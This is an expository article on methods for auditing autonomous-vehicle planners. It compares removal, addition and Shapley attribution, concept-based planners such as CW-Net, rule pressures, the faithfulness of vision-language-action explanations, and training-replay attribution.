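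Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. The toy planner that faced a stopped car and a red light had the same problem. Roelofs and colleagues noted it in 2022 in the case of two pedestrians blocking a car's path, and preferred human labels partly for that reason. It must be common on real roads, because many junctions have several traffic lights showing the same signal. Panda and colleagues mention a scene with a person on the crossing and two red lights. Painting out one light still leaves the person and the other light as reasons to stop, so the audit may well have underestimated how much traffic lights matter.

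Lusvarghi and colleagues solve the junction case by adding cars to an empty road instead of removing them from the scene, much as Refaat and colleagues had suggested. They add one car at a time and measure how far the plan moves from the plan for the empty road. Each car makes the vehicle wait, so both count as relevant. They tested the method on Autoware, an open-source driving system, at a simulated junction.

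Adding objects one at a time can also miss effects that depend on two objects together. Suppose a slow lorry is ahead on a road with two lanes, and a car is alongside in the other lane. The planner's vehicle would overtake the lorry without losing time if the car were absent, and would continue as before if the lorry were absent, but with both present it has to brake. Removing either one from the full scene therefore reveals the whole loss, while adding either one to an empty road shows none.

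The Shapley value covers both situations because it averages an object's effect over all subsets of the other objects. The table shows each method's result if the two objects together shorten the planned path by 10 metres.

| Method | Each car at the junction | Lorry and car on the two-lane road, each |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one object from the full scene | 0 m | 10 m |
| Add one object to an empty road | 10 m | 0 m |
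| Shapley value | 5 m | 5 m |

Shapley values identify every relevant object here, but they are the same in two different situations. At the junction, either car alone is enough to stop the vehicle, while on the two-lane road it takes both objects. An auditor can tell these situations apart by both removing and adding each object, at least when only two objects are involved.

### What the repairs cost

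Autoware needs about 160 milliseconds to compute a new plan. At that speed the methods take the following times for a single scene.

| Method | Runs for 14 objects | Time | Runs for 30 objects | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each object | 15 | 2.4 seconds | 31 | 5 seconds |
| Add each object to an empty road | 15 | 2.4 seconds | 31 | 5 seconds |
| Remove each object and each pair | 106 | 17 seconds | 466 | 75 seconds |
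| Exact Shapley values | 16,384 | 44 minutes | 1.07 billion | 5.4 years |

Removing objects in pairs would reveal the influence of the two cars at the junction, but not that of three traffic lights showing the same red signal, because one light would always remain. Estimating Shapley values from 100 random orders rather than all possible orders would take about three and a half minutes for 14 objects, with some sampling error.

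To get results in real time, Lusvarghi and colleagues trained a small model to predict how far removing each car would move the plan. It takes 0.9 milliseconds per car, with a typical error of 0.5 metres. But they trained it on only one junction, and an auditor who used it would have to check a second learned model as well as the planner.

Besides computing time, exact Shapley values for a camera-based planner require a separate edited image for each subset of objects, which means more than 16,000 images for 14 objects. Most of these images would lack about half the objects in the scene, and inpainting errors would accumulate. Starting from an empty road is no easier, because the tester first has to paint out everything. A learned planner may also behave strangely on a normally busy city street with no traffic, which its training data may rarely have included.

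An auditor can reduce both problems by grouping objects that do the same job. *Agents that Matter* (2026), which is about teams of AI agents rather than road users, describes the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value for grouped members. It averages over the orders in which whole groups can join and the orders within each group. A simpler approach is to paint out all the red lights at a junction together and run the planner once more. The auditor has to know in advance which objects belong together, which is easy for traffic lights but much harder for unexpected combinations of cues that a planner may have learned.

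## Planners built to explain themselves

Some engineers design planners to output a reason with every path, whereas methods such as painting out traffic lights are applied to finished planners that were not designed to explain themselves. The reason may be a named situation such as "close to cyclist", a number for each driving rule, or a written sentence. All of these are easier to read than a heat map, and none needs a baseline. There is much less evidence on whether the stated reason had any part in producing the path.

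### Named concepts in Motional's planner

CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) comes from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, fitted it to an experimental planner and tried it on a real car. *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

The planner scores a set of candidate paths and picks the best. CW-Net puts a classifier before the final scoring stage, which turns the network's internal signals into probabilities for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". The final stage must then use these probabilities to score the paths. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, writes that the vehicle's decisions depend only on the concepts. (Tomov works for Motional and is one of the senior authors.)

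In a simplified example, a planner estimates the probability p of "approaching stopped vehicle", scores driving on at 5 − 10p and stopping at 0, and picks the higher score. At p = 0.2, driving on scores 3, so the car drives on. At p = 0.8, it scores −3, so the car stops. An engineer can set p to zero by hand and see whether the car would then drive on. Editing a heat map would not change what the car does, because the planner doesn't use the map to drive.

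The team trained the classifier on 130 million labelled examples and trained the whole system to copy the original planner's choices, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. On nuPlan, a simulation benchmark for planners, adding the concepts changed performance by less than 1 per cent, so an explainable planner need not drive worse. The two versions may still make different decisions in a particular scene, and the explanations describe only the version with the concepts. If a company audited that version but sold the original, the explanations would not cover the planner it sold.

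The 2024 paper also reports that only 23 per cent of the concepts the classifier signalled matched the labels. This low precision may be partly because some concepts are rare. If a cyclist is close in 2 per cent of scenes, guessing would be right 2 per cent of the time, so 23 per cent is still more than ten times better. MIT News nevertheless describes the concepts as accurate.

A wrong concept prediction can still be the true cause of a decision. If the car stops because the classifier wrongly detects a stopped vehicle, "approaching stopped vehicle" is a faithful explanation. But if most high values of "close to cyclist" occur with no cyclist nearby, the name is misleading, and an auditor can tell that the value rose but not what it represents.

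The number can also carry information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose the classifier tends to output 0.61 for a stopped car on a wet road and 0.64 for the same car on a dry one. The scoring stage could learn to use this difference to detect whether the road is wet, and the display would still read "approaching stopped vehicle".

### What the safety drivers learned

Kenny and colleagues describe three situations on the road in which the concepts corrected a safety driver's mistaken understanding of the car. In the first, they used a variant of CW-Net that computed the concepts after the fact and didn't drive the car. That case therefore tests an explanation added afterwards, the kind CW-Net was meant to improve on.

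In one situation, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The researchers ruled this out with an ordinary removal test, in which they took the cone away and the car still stopped. The concepts on the display showed that the planner was registering a stopped vehicle that didn't exist. Tomov says this explanation helped the team fix the fault.

In another case, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, so the driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist. The concept display suggested otherwise, and the driver became more careful. Later analysis confirmed that the planner's chosen path would have hit the cyclist and that a separate emergency system had braked. Accounts of the cause differ slightly. MIT News writes that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the vehicle detected the cyclist but the planner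 didn't base its decisions on that detection.

This second case shows the method's value. Counting successful stops would have credited the planner with the emergency system's work. An investigator could have discovered this from a log of the planned path and the emergency braking, much as the NTSB did for Tempe, but the concepts gave the driver a reason for suspicion before anyone had examined a log.

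An online study with 120 people tested whether the explanations also help people who aren't professional test drivers. The online studies in the *Nature* version used real driving situations from Las Vegas, and MIT News reports that explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do.

Better prediction is a safety benefit for someone who may have to take over, but it is weak evidence about what causes the planner's decisions. A lamp wired to the planner's brake command would let people predict braking almost perfectly without explaining why the planner brakes. Lead author Eoin Kenny calls CW-Net "causally faithful" because the decision has to pass through the concepts. That argument is based on the design, and neither the driver's predictions nor the online study could confirm it.

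The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) notes that nobody has yet shown that CW-Net's explanations arrive early enough for a driver to intervene reliably.

### The pressure of six driving rules

Approval authorities think about driving more in terms of rules than drivers do. In *Learning to Explain While Planning*, Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026) built a planner that reports a number for each of six rules: avoid collisions, stay in the lane, keep to the speed limit, stay within the vehicle's physical limits, drive smoothly and make progress along the route.

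It is a diffusion planner, which refines random noise into a path as Alpamayo does. During training, Ye and colleagues added a penalty for breaking each rule to the usual reward for imitating human drivers. For collisions, the penalty starts when the vehicle comes closer to another road user than

d = 0.5 + 0.8c + c²/8,

where c is the closing speed in metres per second and d is in metres. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the safe distance is 0.5 + 4 + 3.1 = 7.6 metres.

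The pressure of a rule is the size of the gradient of its penalty with respect to the planned path:

gᵢ = √(‖∇ₓJᵢ‖² / D).

Here Jᵢ is the penalty for rule i, X is the path and D is the number of coordinates in it. The pressure is high when a slight change to the path would greatly reduce the penalty. In the example, a plan that leaves 6 metres gets a high collision pressure, and one that leaves 9 metres gets almost none.

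This makes the numbers easy to misread. If a pedestrian steps out and the planner brakes early enough to leave plenty of room, the collision pressure is close to zero because the plan already satisfies the rule, even though the pedestrian is the whole reason for braking. Pressure measures what a rule would still change about the plan, so it does not show what had already made the car brake, which is what an investigator needs to know.

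The formula also uses only the path and the scene, so two planners that choose the same path in the same scene get the same six pressures, even if one brakes because of the pedestrian and the other because of a dashboard light. Anyone could compute the pressures for a human driver's path too.

Computing the gradients takes time, so Ye and colleagues trained a small added component to estimate them from the planner's internal signals. Across three sets of simulated drives, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.54 to 0.57 with the true pressures and matched them on the strongest rule 71 to 72 per cent of the time. It takes 8 milliseconds instead of 63, which is useful in a moving car. An auditor working from recordings can wait the 63 milliseconds and has little reason to use the estimates.

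Ye and colleagues then checked whether high pressure was followed by the matching kind of problem, within two seconds for collisions and eight seconds for the other rules. The next table shows the average within-scenario rank correlations on the main validation set.

| Rule | Frames followed by the matching event (%) | Correlation, true pressure | Correlation, estimated pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
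| Collision | 2.37 | 0.234 | 0.160 |
| Lane | 49.31 | 0.314 | 0.234 |
| Speed limit | 6.87 | 0.303 | 0.297 |
| Physical limits | 0.013 | 0.112 | 0.159 |
| Comfort | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.122 |
| Progress | 47.06 | 0.343 | 0.316 |

Shuffling the frames within each scenario nearly eliminates the correlations, so the link is real. It is also weak, especially for collisions, and there were too few events to say much about physical limits or comfort.

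Ye and colleagues also report an average precision of 0.51 for collisions, which looks stronger than it is. Average precision measures how well ranking frames by estimated pressure puts the dangerous ones first. They compare it with the 2.4 per cent of frames that are followed by a collision. But the tenth of frames with the highest estimated pressure contained only 1.6 times as many collisions as a random tenth would. If the average precision and this ratio came from the same pool of frames, the average precision couldn't exceed about 0.3. The researchers probably averaged over scenarios that contained a collision, where a random ranking would also score well above 2.4 per cent.

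Even a strong correlation would show only that a path passing close to another car tends to end badly, which a hand-written check on the path could also report. The added component reads the planner's signals without altering the plan, so the pressures don't influence the path in use. Ye and colleagues leave tests that intervene on the planner to future work.

Training with the rules raised the collision score from 87.0 to 92.1 out of 100 and the overall score from 68.9 to 70.6 on the hardest of the three test sets. But on the main validation set, the overall score fell from 82.7 to 81.4 because the planner made less progress.

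### Sentences about the drive

Vision-language-action models can generate text explaining their decisions, as Alpamayo does before it produces a path. Even though the text comes first, the path may not depend on it, because the component that produces the path also has access to the images.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) separate text that improves the driving from text that reflects how the model chose the path. They also distinguish two standards of faithfulness. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the text to cause the path. If a tester replaces "keep lane" with "turn right" without changing the images, the path must turn right. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the scene, the text and the path agree with one another.

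Agreement is necessary but not sufficient for the stronger standard. A model could compute the decision to brake from the images alone and then generate a sensible sentence about the pedestrian.

In a first study, an annotator compared the texts Alpamayo produced on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often produced more accurate paths even where its text was no better or had become worse. Foutter and colleagues reasonably call the evidence for a link between text and path inconclusive. Bad text beside a good path suggests, but doesn't show, that the path is independent of the text, because the path may depend on the parts that were right.

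The researchers then trained their own planner to be consistent. A second model, Pinocchio, checked five links: from the scene to its description, from the description to the justification, from the justification to the named manoeuvre, and from both the manoeuvre and the justification to the path. Before reinforcement learning, 27.7 per cent of the planner's answers on about 20,000 German driving scenes passed all five checks. Rewarding only accurate paths raised this to 43.4 per cent, and adding the results of Pinocchio's checks to the reward raised it to 61.4 per cent. The average path error was 4.32 metres with Pinocchio's checks in the reward and 4.17 metres without them.

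So nearly two answers in five still contained a contradiction after training aimed at removing them. The improvement may also be a little flattering, because Google's Gemini both supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio and judged the final answers. (Gemini agreed with a majority of human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of a sample, depending on the link.)

One test added hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 images. Gemini judged whether the text and the path were each appropriate to the hazard, and whether they were consistent with each other.

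| Planner | Text responded (%) | Path responded (%) | Both, and matching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2 | 31.8 | 7.6 |
| Trained to match expert reasoning | 9.1 | 21.2 | 4.5 |
| Trained on path error alone | 16.7 | 24.2 | 4.5 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 4.6 |

Foutter and colleagues describe the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but the difference is five scenes against three. All four planners did badly, and none had seen AI-generated images in training. In one scene, Alpamayo's written plan was to yield to a cyclist, but it steered without slowing down.

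The planner trained with Pinocchio changed its path appropriately in 21 scenes but its text in only 12 (middle columns). So in at least nine scenes, the path responded to a hazard that the text did not adequately address. If Gemini judged these scenes correctly, information about the hazard reached the path without passing through an adequate written reason.

When a tester alters the image and both the text and the path change, the text may not have caused the path to change, because both depend on the image. To isolate the text's effect, the tester has to keep the image fixed and edit the words. Foutter and colleagues define this experiment but consider it impractical as a training objective, and they don't report its results for any of the four planners. It should still be practical as a spot check on a few hundred scenes.

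### Reasons written with the answer in view

Driving models learn to write explanations from examples, often written by a larger model. Developers commonly show the larger model the path that the human driver went on to take. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects the explanations.

They chose 100 scenes with hard braking, stopping or sharp turns, and had the same teacher explain each one twice. The instructions were identical except that one version included ten points from the path the car later took. Two annotators rated all 200 explanations without knowing which version had produced each one.

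When the teacher was given the future path, 50 per cent of its explanations contained a severe hallucination, meaning an invented object, event or traffic sign that affected the reasoning, compared with 29 per cent when it wasn't. One explanation justified a turn by citing a mandatory-turn sign that wasn't there. In paired comparisons, annotators preferred the explanation written without the future path in 60.5 per cent of judgements and the one written with it in 24 per cent, with the rest tied.

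The difference is large, and it can be attributed to the path information because nothing else changed. The scenes were deliberately difficult, so the rates may be lower in ordinary traffic. The study tested a teacher that writes training examples, so it doesn't directly show whether a planner's own text causes its path. But a planner trained on such examples learns from explanations that were written backwards from the answer. An investigator who gives a language model the recording of a crash and asks why the car swerved creates the same conditions.

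Huang and colleagues' remedy is to withhold the candidate paths until the model has written a decision. On 500 test scenes with six candidate paths each, one small model chose correctly 28.1 per cent of the time when it saw everything at once and 56.6 per cent when it had to decide first. Reinforcement learning raised this to 77.9 per cent. However, the model can still see the scene when it picks a path, so its choice need not follow from the written decision. Huang and colleagues did not edit the decision to test whether the choice depends on it.

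### Tracing a choice back to training

In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) explain a simulated car's choices by the bad experiences it had in training, such as leaving the road. They log every training update, replay the log without selected experiences and check whether the choice changes.

The method can explain why the car chose one action over a specified alternative by identifying the training experiences responsible. In one example, the car steered left and braked instead of accelerating straight on because going straight in the same situation had taken it off the road in training episode 435. Without that experience, it would have gone straight. In 46 of 47 such decisions, deleting or neutralising a small group of bad experiences switched the car to the specified alternative. On the full driving task, the trained car reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. It reached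 the goal from none when all the bad experiences from the final training stage were deleted. However, these made up more than a fifth of that stage's updates, and deleting any fifth might have done some damage.

The replay gives exact causal evidence about the logged training, but it works only for a car whose learned values fit in a table, with one value for each combination of situation and action. For a neural network, Irfan and colleagues expect to need approximations that would require their own faithfulness checks. The replay also can't show how the car would have explored differently if it had trained again from scratch.

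### The missing experiments

Built-in explanations mainly help an auditor establish what the system registered. They are less useful for finding out what would have changed its decision or whether it relies on the wrong things. The next table lists what each kind of explanation could contribute and the experiment that would strengthen it.

| Explanation | What it can tell an auditor | Experiment it still needs |
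|---|---|---|
| Concepts (CW-Net) | Which named situations the planner registered | Change one concept's value, rerun the scoring and measure the path change in metres |
| Rule pressures | Which rules the chosen path strains | Change the scene or the rules in training, and test whether the pressures predict the change in the plan |
| Written reasons | What the model put into words at the time | Edit the text with the images fixed, then edit the images with the text fixed |
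| Training experiences (D'BEAST) | Which logged event produced a preference | Retrain without the event, using a neural network |

CW-Net is the best placed of these planners because it uses its concepts to make the decision and an engineer can change them. Passing the experiment in the table would show that the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" made the car brake, but not what made the classifier activate that concept. In the brake-light example, the classifier might learn to activate it whenever the dashboard light comes on. The display would then show a plausible reason for every stop and hide the fault.

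A fixed list of concepts or rules leaves out any cue its designers didn't think of, and a written explanation may omit it too. Pixel attribution covers the whole image, including the dashboard, although its scores have weaknesses. An engineer could combine concepts with pixel attribution by attributing a concept's probability to the pixels, which also avoids having to reduce a whole path to one number. If the dashboard light stood out, covering it would show whether the concept's probability and the braking both depend on it.
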